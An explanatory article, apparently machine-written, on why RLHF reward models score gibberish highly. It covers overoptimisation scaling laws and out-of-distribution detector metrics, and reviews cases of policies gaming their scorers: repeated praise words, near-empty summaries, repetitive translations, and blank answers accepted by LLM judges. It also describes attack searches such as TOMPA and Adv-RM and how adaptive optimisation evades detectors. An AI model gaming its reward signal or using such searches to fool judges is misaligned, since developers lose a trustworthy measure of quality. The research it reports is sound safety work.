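# Why reward models give high scores to gibberish, and whether detectors can catch it

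## What a reward model learns and what lies outside its training data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then train a language model (the policy) to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works only as long as the score reflects what people would like for whatever text the policy writes, and sometimes the score fails to do so. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. An automated search found strings of code fragments and broken words in several languages that scored +43.78 on average, while GPT-5's answers to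 the same 100 prompts averaged +17.48.

People can easily see that such strings are nonsense. Whether a program can flag them reliably, and keep doing so when a model is trained against it, depends a good deal on what produces the high score.

### One number out of a language model

The last layer of an ordinary language model turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A reward model keeps nearly all of that network but replaces the last layer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes removing the layer that predicts tokens and training the rest to output a single number, the score. In the common version, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the new layer computes the score from a single vector, the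 internal state at the last token of the response.

The training signal consists of comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking breaks up into pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The Skywork model learned from 26 million pairs, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, selected from a pool of 40 million with a mixture of human and machine labelling. They used only the standard objective, which comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

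$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training widens gaps in favor of the preferred answer, and the loss sets no upper limit on them because a wider gap always lowers it a little. At a gap of 4, the loss is still 0.018.

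Now add 40 to both scores. The gap is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out. For any function $C(x)$ of the prompt alone,

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+C(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+C(x)\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

so no amount of preference data settles which $C(x)$ a network ends up with. A score of +43 therefore has no fixed meaning. It might be superb for one prompt and middling for another, and a rule that flagged everything above +30 would have no footing in the training objective. Practitioners patch this as they need to. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores by one constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but not the differences between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine scores from several reward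 models, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair towards being centred on zero.

$C(x)$ cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the gap between them does not depend on it. The gibberish scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Under the formula, a gap of that size implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

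Training never tested those odds, because the loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset and has no term for a string unlike any in those pairs. The network still gives such a string a score.

### How optimisation leaves the preference data behind

In RLHF the policy starts as a copy of a language model $\pi_0$ that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy $\pi$ to maximise

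$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

averaged over prompts. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of its starting model, and $\beta$ sets the rate. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use it. The charge is heavy when the policy favours text that the starting model found very improbable, which ought to cover most gibberish.

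A large enough reward can still outweigh the KL penalty. Suppose a policy always answers with one particular string of 100 tokens, each of which had a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model. The KL divergence is about 1,382. At $\beta=0.02$ the penalty is 27.6 points, slightly more than the 26.3 that gibberish gained over GPT-5's answers. Halving $\beta$ lowers the penalty to 13.8 points, so the gain outweighs it. (Zhang and colleagues allowed strings of up to 2,048 tokens, and longer strings incur larger penalties.) Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does not itself correct the reward model's errors. It also penalizes real improvement, since a policy has to move away from its starting point to get better.

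Best-of-n involves no training. It draws n responses from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes the output distribution very little. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the bound on its KL divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand, both far below 1,382. Best-of-n can only pick from what the starting model already writes, so it should return misleading or padded prose far more often than gibberish. However, it also over-optimises when n is large and the reward model has errors.

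With reinforcement learning, the drift has no such limit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces it through the standard recipe. Labellers compare pairs of responses from the starting model, and the reward model is fitted to those comparisons. After its first update, the policy writes text from a different distribution. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the parameters that fit best on the starting model's responses are generally not the ones that fit best on the current policy's. The paper shows that this holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses does not solve the problem.

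The policy drifts towards whatever scores well, including text that scores well by mistake, and the further it drifts, the fewer comparisons there are to correct the mistakes. Reward overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward, the score that training pushes up, keeps rising while true quality falls. Asking people to judge quality at every step is expensive, so many experiments use a larger reward model instead. The policy never trains on this model's score, which is called the gold reward.

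### Padding, noise and strings that a search has found

The usual term for an input unlike a model's training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The term covers kinds of text that have very little in common.

Some text outside the training data is readable but has too much of one feature. The best-known case is length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) explains that people tend to prefer detailed answers, which have more words, so reward models learn to favor word count along with detail. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Each sentence of a padded answer would be normal in the preference data, and only the answer's length is unusual. Flattery raises scores in much the same way.

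Random gibberish is far stranger as text but much less of a threat. Zhang and colleagues also gave the Skywork model sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly at random. These scored −3.42 on average, and none scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Training a policy to maximize reward would therefore not push it toward such text.

Optimised gibberish looks as meaningless to a reader as random sequences do, but a search has selected it for its score. Zhang and colleagues take the contrast between −3.42 and +43.78 as evidence that unfamiliarity alone does not produce high scores, and for this model that seems right. High-scoring strings are presumably a tiny part of all possible nonsense, and it takes optimisation to find them. A detector that caught every random sequence might still miss the padded answers, which are close to the training data, and its success on random sequences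 would be weak evidence that it could catch optimised strings.

### No error bar on the score

A standard reward model has no output to indicate that an input is unlike its training data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, notes that the usual RLHF setup relies on point predictions (single scores) and so neglects epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

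A reward model's scores give a probability only when two responses are compared. The "confidence" that Liu and colleagues use to filter data, for example, is $\sigma$ of a score difference. By the algebra in Lambert's book, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a single score can't be a probability, although the book at one point loosely describes it as the probability that a text is of high quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is stricter, stating that a single score has no probabilistic meaning and that any use that needs calibrated confidence requires a further calibration step.

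A predicted probability near 0.5 for a pair of responses can have two causes. People may disagree about which response is better (InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time), or the training data may have contained nothing like either response. But as the odds of 260 billion to one show, a model can also make a prediction far from 0.5 when it lacks relevant training data. Any warning that a response is unlike the training data therefore has to come from an additional measure, such as an energy score computed from a model's outputs, an estimate of how probable the text is, its distance from the training examples, or the disagreement among several reward models.

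### What a detector does and how to grade it

An OOD detector gives each input a score for strangeness and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe the two ways it can go wrong: it can flag an ordinary input or miss a strange one, and raising the threshold trades fewer errors of the one sort for more of the other. Take ten made-up responses, five of them gibberish and five ordinary, with these detector scores:

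| Response type | Detector scores (higher = stranger) |
|---|---|
| Gibberish | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.0, 3.2 |
| Ordinary | 7.9, 4.1, 2.8, 1.9, 1.2 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen strange input scores above a randomly chosen ordinary one. The gibberish response scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of one gibberish and one ordinary response, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. A tie would count as half. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5.

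*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines FPR@95 as the chance that an ordinary input raises a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the strange ones. With only five strange inputs, that means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop just below 3.2. Two of the five ordinary responses then raise an alarm, and the FPR@95 is 40%. That is too many good answers to throw away, even though the AUROC of 0.84 sounds respectable.

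Some papers use the same name for the share of strange inputs that pass when the threshold is set to keep 95% of ordinary inputs. In the table, that threshold is 7.9 and three of the five gibberish responses pass, so the figure is 60%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes both conventions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses the second and reports an average of 66.5% across 14 image classifiers, so about two thirds of the strange images passed as ordinary.

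A reward model can also score a strange input correctly. The random token sequences were about as strange as text can be, and the reward model rightly gave them low scores. Paplhám and colleagues measured how closely detecting unfamiliar inputs matches detecting errors, using images that had about fifty human labels each. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they detected OOD images, and again by how well they found the inputs where the classifier had avoidable error. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for mildly unfamiliar images and 0.04 for very unfamiliar ones. They agreed more on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

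They also describe the best possible detector, which computes the ratio of an input's probability under the source of strange inputs to its probability under the source of ordinary ones. No detector is best in general, because the best one depends on where the strange text comes from.

### Three test conditions

For reward models, strange text can come from three places, and the evidence on detectors divides accordingly.

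In the simplest test, a researcher collects a fixed set of unfamiliar text, such as random tokens or answers from another domain, and runs the detector over it once. The test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, and its result holds for text of that kind.

In a more realistic test, the researcher trains a policy against the reward model alone, then runs the detector on the policy's outputs. These outputs are what RLHF produces when it goes wrong. But training gave the policy no incentive to evade the detector, so any output that evades it does so by accident.

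Under adaptive optimisation, the search also takes the detector into account, for example by maximising the reward minus some multiple of the detector's score. With the threshold at 5, the detector catches four of the five gibberish responses in the table and misses the one that scored 3.2. If that response also has a high reward, the catch rate falls from 80% to zero once an adaptive policy finds it and produces only that response, even though the detector hasn't changed.

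This last condition arises in ordinary training as well as in attacks. A developer who subtracts a detector's score from the reward, or drops flagged responses before each update, is training the policy toward responses the detector doesn't flag.

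## Training runs in which policies drifted into nonsense

Policies have ended up writing gibberish when nobody was attacking the reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The policy was given 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote 24 more. In one experiment, the reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier the team had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones.

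Without a KL penalty, the policy continued three unrelated passages with the same line in all six samples that the paper prints: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at each end. The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output. That produced strings of "instantly" and "prisingly", the names Liam and Chloe, and the phrase "Love this ride". Both policies averaged a reward of about +8.0, equivalent to a 99.97% chance of a positive review. The vocabulary presumably comes from the way people praise products.

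This classifier learned from review labels instead of the comparisons usually used to train reward models. It had also never seen fiction, so even sensible continuations were unlike its training data. The missing KL penalty also matters a great deal. When the team trained on human judgements of the same task, they adjusted $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always writes the same string can stay within 10 nats only if the starting model would write that string at least once in about 22,000 tries, and 24 tokens of "easily easily" are surely far rarer than that.

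A bug in the same project shows what the KL penalty does when the reward is wrong. It reversed the sign of the reward, which according to the paper would usually produce incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the policy near natural language while pushing it toward the lowest ratings. The paper describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

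### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies with best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

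The gold reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both constants take different values for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

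Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so they were harder to over-optimise. For example, with invented best-of-n values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 4. If $\beta$ falls to 0.20, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size, and only $\beta$ changed.

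More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and training on the same data four times instead of once did not help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments produced no explicit law for dataset size. Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

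When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold reward at any given KL distance from the initial policy stayed the same. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty keeps a policy away from gibberish only by keeping it close to the initial policy.

A policy's gold reward can fall while its answers remain readable. The paper's sample answers, which come from best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy, are all readable. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the starting policy gave "A sponge" among its first ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

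The gold model could also miss gibberish. It is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and if it shared their mistakes about some kind of nonsense, both curves would keep rising. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not carry over to human judges. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality as judged by GPT-4. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

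### Nonsense that the training data left room for

Gao and colleagues expected out-of-distribution errors to account for most of the fall, but their experiments did not isolate those errors. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) isolated them in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, using Sudoku grids written out as text. A policy had to complete a grid from its beginning, and a classifier trained on valid and invalid grids supplied the reward. Every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1.

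The classifier correctly classified 96.5% of held-out grids. It accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. Reinforcement learning then pushed the average reward above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the completed grids were valid. The researchers wanted to demonstrate the failure, so they tuned the KL penalty for the highest reward. The result is therefore not an estimate of what a careful developer would get.

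Similar gaps appeared in real data. One policy learned to summarise groups of news articles and was rewarded for summaries that every article supported. After training, more than 90% of its summaries had two tokens or fewer, while the shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven. A summary that short can hardly contradict anything, and the training data contained no examples that short labelled as bad.

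Another policy was trained to translate German into English, with rewards from BLEURT, a neural network trained on expert ratings of translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations were very repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. For long source texts, BLEURT gave very repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and translations with under 20% repetition an average of 42.3, so repetition did not lower the reward. As training went on, long translations became more repetitive while the reward rose. One of them ends by repeating "and then, you know" many times. Stronger KL penalties did not remove the problem, which makes this case more worrying than the GPT-2 one.

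Some nonsense came from patterns in the data. In a Chinese-to-English translation experiment, the reward model scored each word for errors. Experts had marked about 95% of occurrences of "conduct" as error-free, and a policy trained on this reward began inserting the word where it made no sense, as in countries that "have been able to conduct the evidence". A detector that looks only for unfamiliar words would probably miss this misuse.

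Policies trained with RLHF on general dialogue can also drift into nonsense. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list "repetitive and meaningless text" among the common results of over-optimisation, along with excessive caution and answers that stray from what the user wanted. They gave GPT-4 this list as a guide for labelling responses while developing a detector. The label was only "overoptimised", so it does not show how many of the responses were gibberish.

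### A video model that collapsed within a hundred steps

The most detailed recent record of a collapse is in *CORE*, where Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model, against a fixed reward model. The reward model had learned from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its input was the generator's compressed internal representation of a video, so training never required finished frames.

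With nothing to hold the generator near real video, the reward reached about 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, within some 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, had grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. The researchers then added an anchor, an extra loss that kept training the generator on real videos. It has much the same purpose as a KL penalty, and it slowed the damage:

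| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree is the percentage of videos with substantial motion. If this test used 72 videos, as another analysis in the paper did, the number with substantial motion fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose because a subject that hardly moves looks the same in every frame. Anyone watching only that measure would have thought the model was improving.

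The reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones even before this training, with averages of 0.666 and 0.551. By step 1,000 the averages were 0.781 and 0.540, so optimisation had roughly doubled the existing error. The exact figures should be treated with some caution. A plot of a run with the anchor shows no clear upward trend in reward over 2,500 updates. In another table, a fixed-reward run at step 500 has a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01, so in that run image quality deteriorated but the videos still had motion.

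Su and colleagues propose retraining the reward model as the generator changes. Before each generator update, they update the part of the reward model that produces the score ten times, using the generator's latest output and real videos that people had preferred or rejected. This trains it to rank preferred real videos above generated and rejected ones. The generator gets no extra reward for scoring higher than a real video for the same prompt, and a further term pulls its internal features towards that video's.

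Under this scheme the reward model stopped scoring generated videos above real ones, and scores for both stayed near 0.55. At step 600 the dynamic degree was 86.72, and the average of six quality measures was 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original model. Imaging quality still fell from 67.91 to 64.40, and subject consistency fell to 92.89.

Retraining the reward model was not enough without the other changes. When the generator had a fixed target score and no pull towards real features, the dynamic degree fell from 89.67 at step 300 to 19.44 by step 750. With the relative target, the reward loss was zero on 44% of generator steps, so some of the stability presumably comes from optimising less.

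A language model trained with RLHF would probably not collapse this quickly. The video reward is a smooth function of the generator's internal state, and its gradient flows directly back into the generator through one step of the generation process. A language model writes discrete tokens, so RLHF usually has to learn from the scores of finished responses instead.

### Recent language model runs, and other ways to collapse

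Some language model training runs in 2025 and 2026 ended in empty or repetitive text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained on scores from a larger language model began giving generic, content-free responses to questions.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques of answers. Part of its reward, the process reward, measured how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in a long run, it produced very long responses that repeated identical critiques. The process reward rose while a separate reward for the outcome fell, which made the problem easy to see. In response, the researchers instructed the model judging similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

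Garbled output can have causes other than a reward model's mistake. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traced collapses in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to its reuse of text from older versions of the policy. When such a text contains a token that is very improbable under the current policy, the tokens after it continue a passage that the policy would hardly ever write, and training on them can ruin the model. Leaving those later tokens out of the update prevented the collapse, but leaving out only the improbable tokens did not.

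The reward curve helps separate these explanations. If the score is high on the garbled text itself, as in the GPT-2 runs, the scorer has made an error, whatever else went wrong. If the score drops as the text falls apart, the fault is more likely in the training procedure. A scoring error still doesn't explain all of the behaviour. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to narrow a policy to a few outputs, even when others are equally good. This may be part of why the GPT-2 policy wrote the same line for every passage.

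We can't estimate from these studies how often RLHF ends in gibberish, because they cover runs that somebody chose to report. Pang and colleagues say that they show reward gaming exists but leave open how easily it happens. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that the failure "rarely looks like total task collapse" and that its most common form is exaggerated surface features such as length and deference. Lambert likewise describes models that have had too much RLHF as verbose, sycophantic or rigid. Gibberish may be more common than published cases suggest, because a developer who sees it in a run will probably stop the run, change a setting and start again without publishing the result.

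## Experiments that search for high-scoring gibberish

An ordinary training run produces only the text its policy happens to write, so we learn little from it about what else a reward model would score highly. A deliberate search can cover more, and two research groups have trained language models solely to find bad responses with high scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for meaningless text, using a method called TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack). In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for bad responses of any kind, using a method called Adv-RM.

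### Searching outside natural language

Language models are poorly suited to exploring nonsense because nearly everything they write is fluent. TOMPA therefore garbles the attack policy's output before it reaches the reward model. The policy writes an ordinary answer as a sequence of numbered tokens, and TOMPA swaps each number for another using a fixed table. The reward model then scores the resulting text together with the original prompt.

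The policy then learns from the score through GRPO. For each prompt it writes eight responses, and GRPO compares each score $R_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest become less likely. The update changes the probabilities of the policy's own tokens, but the reward model scored the garbled version. Over many updates, the policy therefore shifts towards words that the table turns into high-scoring text. The attacker needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients.

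Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. In identity token mapping, the numbers stay the same but the attacker and the target use different tokenizers, so the same number can stand for different text. In random permutation, both use the same tokenizer, and the table randomly shuffles the vocabulary but leaves control tokens in place. The researchers trained the attack policies on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and let them write up to 2,048 tokens. They then tested each policy on 100 new prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

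| Target reward model | Text scored | Mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| | Identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| | Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 answers | +8.12 | – |
| | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| | Identity mapping | +16.86 | 97.9% |
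| | Random permutation | +14.81 | 92.9% |

A few outliers do not explain the averages. In the permutation attack on the Llama model, even the lowest of the eight scores for each prompt averaged +42.78. The same attack on the Qwen model failed on 57 of 800 responses, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which no response beat GPT-5.

The printed samples repeat a few fragments many times. In response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one sample contained no story but scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. The success rate compares scores without any human ratings, but judging by the samples, readers would almost certainly prefer the coherent responses.

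A quirk of the setup may have helped one of the four attacks, the identity attack on the Llama model. Its sample keeps repeating a placeholder token that Llama's developers reserved for future use. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, and TOMPA replaces any token number too high for Llama with Llama's last token, which is this placeholder. Ordinary text never contains the placeholder, and a simple filter could delete it. The main result does not depend on it, because the identity attack on the Qwen model ran in the opposite direction, and neither that attack nor the permutation attacks had any numbers to replace.

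### How the scores climbed

Garbling alone did not produce high scores. For the Llama model, the permuted responses averaged −18.15 before training, well below the −3.42 of random tokens, and only nine out of 800 (1.125%) beat GPT-5. The table stayed the same throughout, so the rise to +43.78 came entirely from changes in the policy.

The low starting scores did not hinder the search, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. If seven responses score −20 and one scores −12, the update favours the better one as strongly as if the scores had been +20 and +28. The policy therefore doesn't need to find an excellent string by chance, as long as the bad ones vary in score and there is a path along which scores keep rising.

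A search can therefore reach, step by step, the rare inputs that random sampling misses. None of the 800 random sequences tried against the Llama model succeeded, so the true success rate for random text is probably below 0.4%. But there are more than $10^{10{,}000}$ possible sequences of 2,048 Llama tokens, so even if only a tiny fraction would succeed, an optimiser would have many to find.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a string is needed to get a high score from the reward model. They shortened the responses from the identity attack on the Llama model in steps of 256 tokens and scored each version. The shortest versions scored below zero, and longer ones had modest positive scores, all below GPT-5's average. The mean was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and jumped to above +30 at the full 2,048.

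They interpret the jump as a dependence on length. But cutting a response also removes its ending, and the score depends on the internal state at the last token, so the final 256 tokens may contain something that would raise the score of a much shorter text. Attaching them to a short opening would help separate the two explanations. Training also scored only complete responses, so the policy was not trained to write openings that score well on their own. A cap on response length might block these particular strings, but shorter high-scoring ones could still exist.

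### Setting one reward model against another

Adv-RM has no garbling step. Its attack policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes directly to the reward model, and can drift as far from sensible text as the objective takes it. Since high-scoring responses are usually good, the method needs some sign that a response is bad, and it uses the score of a second reward model. With $R_1$ as the target's score and $R_2$ as the second model's, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the aim is

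$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to prompt $x$. During training, a response that clears this threshold earns $R_1-\lambda R_2$. Any other response earns $R_1$ minus a constant large enough to put it below every response that clears the threshold.

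Bukharin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from 8, 10 and 12, so the objective gives much more weight to the second model's score than to the target's. With $\lambda=10$ and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 3 on the target and 0 on the second model earns 3 points, while one that scores 0.5 and −2 earns 20.5. Adv-RM therefore mostly searches for text that scores very low on the second model and slightly higher than usual on the target, whereas TOMPA searches for the highest score it can get.

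The attack's success depended on both the threshold and the unequal weighting. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a synthetic setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The target and the second model were 8-billion-parameter networks trained on the same gold-labelled comparisons, and they differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. Under a strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above the starting model's average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. The full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts. The rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights for the two models and to zero without the threshold. Removing a final filter, which keeps only responses with unusually large disagreement, lowered it to 73.3%.

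The strict success rate on held-out prompts was 100% when the researchers picked whichever of four responses had the largest disagreement. They also tried plain over-optimisation, training a policy on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. This succeeded on only 1.3% of held-out prompts, and most of the responses were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, never met the strict criterion. A reward model can therefore look fairly safe after an ordinary training run even if a search aimed at its errors succeeds on every prompt.

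The three real targets were among the top models on the first version of RewardBench. Four annotators, who did not know which method produced which response, compared 50 pairs per method. Two large language models judged a larger set. The table shows how often each judge preferred the response the target scored lower.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Plain over-optimisation, human judges |
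|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

With so few pairs, 83% and 79% have standard errors of five to six points, too large to rank one above the other. The 24% from Llama 405B is much lower. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial responses can also fool language models acting as judges. Another possible reason is that a judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation, so an inconsistent verdict counted against the attack.

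The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to text without punctuation. Only the second kind contains meaningless text, so the success rates in the table cover bad responses in general, not just gibberish.

Attacks found on one model rarely worked on another. Bukharin and colleagues saw weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Part of this result follows from how they searched for attacks. When they attacked the Skywork model and the larger Nemotron, they used the smaller Nemotron as a second model, and the search penalised responses that scored highly on both. For attacks on the smaller Nemotron, the second model was an in-house one, so the failure of those attacks on the larger Nemotron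 is better evidence that using several reward models could help catch bad responses.

Adv-RM searches for responses that reward models disagree about, so a detector based on disagreement should do well on them almost by construction. The search cannot find errors that the models share, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They wanted training examples for more robust reward models, and responses that two models disagree about are convenient for that purpose. TOMPA's search could find shared errors, but Zhang and colleagues did not report whether strings found on one reward model also raise another's score.

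### Near-empty answers that pass a judge

In mathematics and other subjects where questions have known answers, developers often use a language model as the judge, or verifier. Given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, it labels the response correct or incorrect instead of scoring it on an open scale. It can give meaningless responses a favorable result too, by labeling them correct.

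The strings can be very short. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tests ten responses with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. On average across five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them as correct 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. The rates were 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

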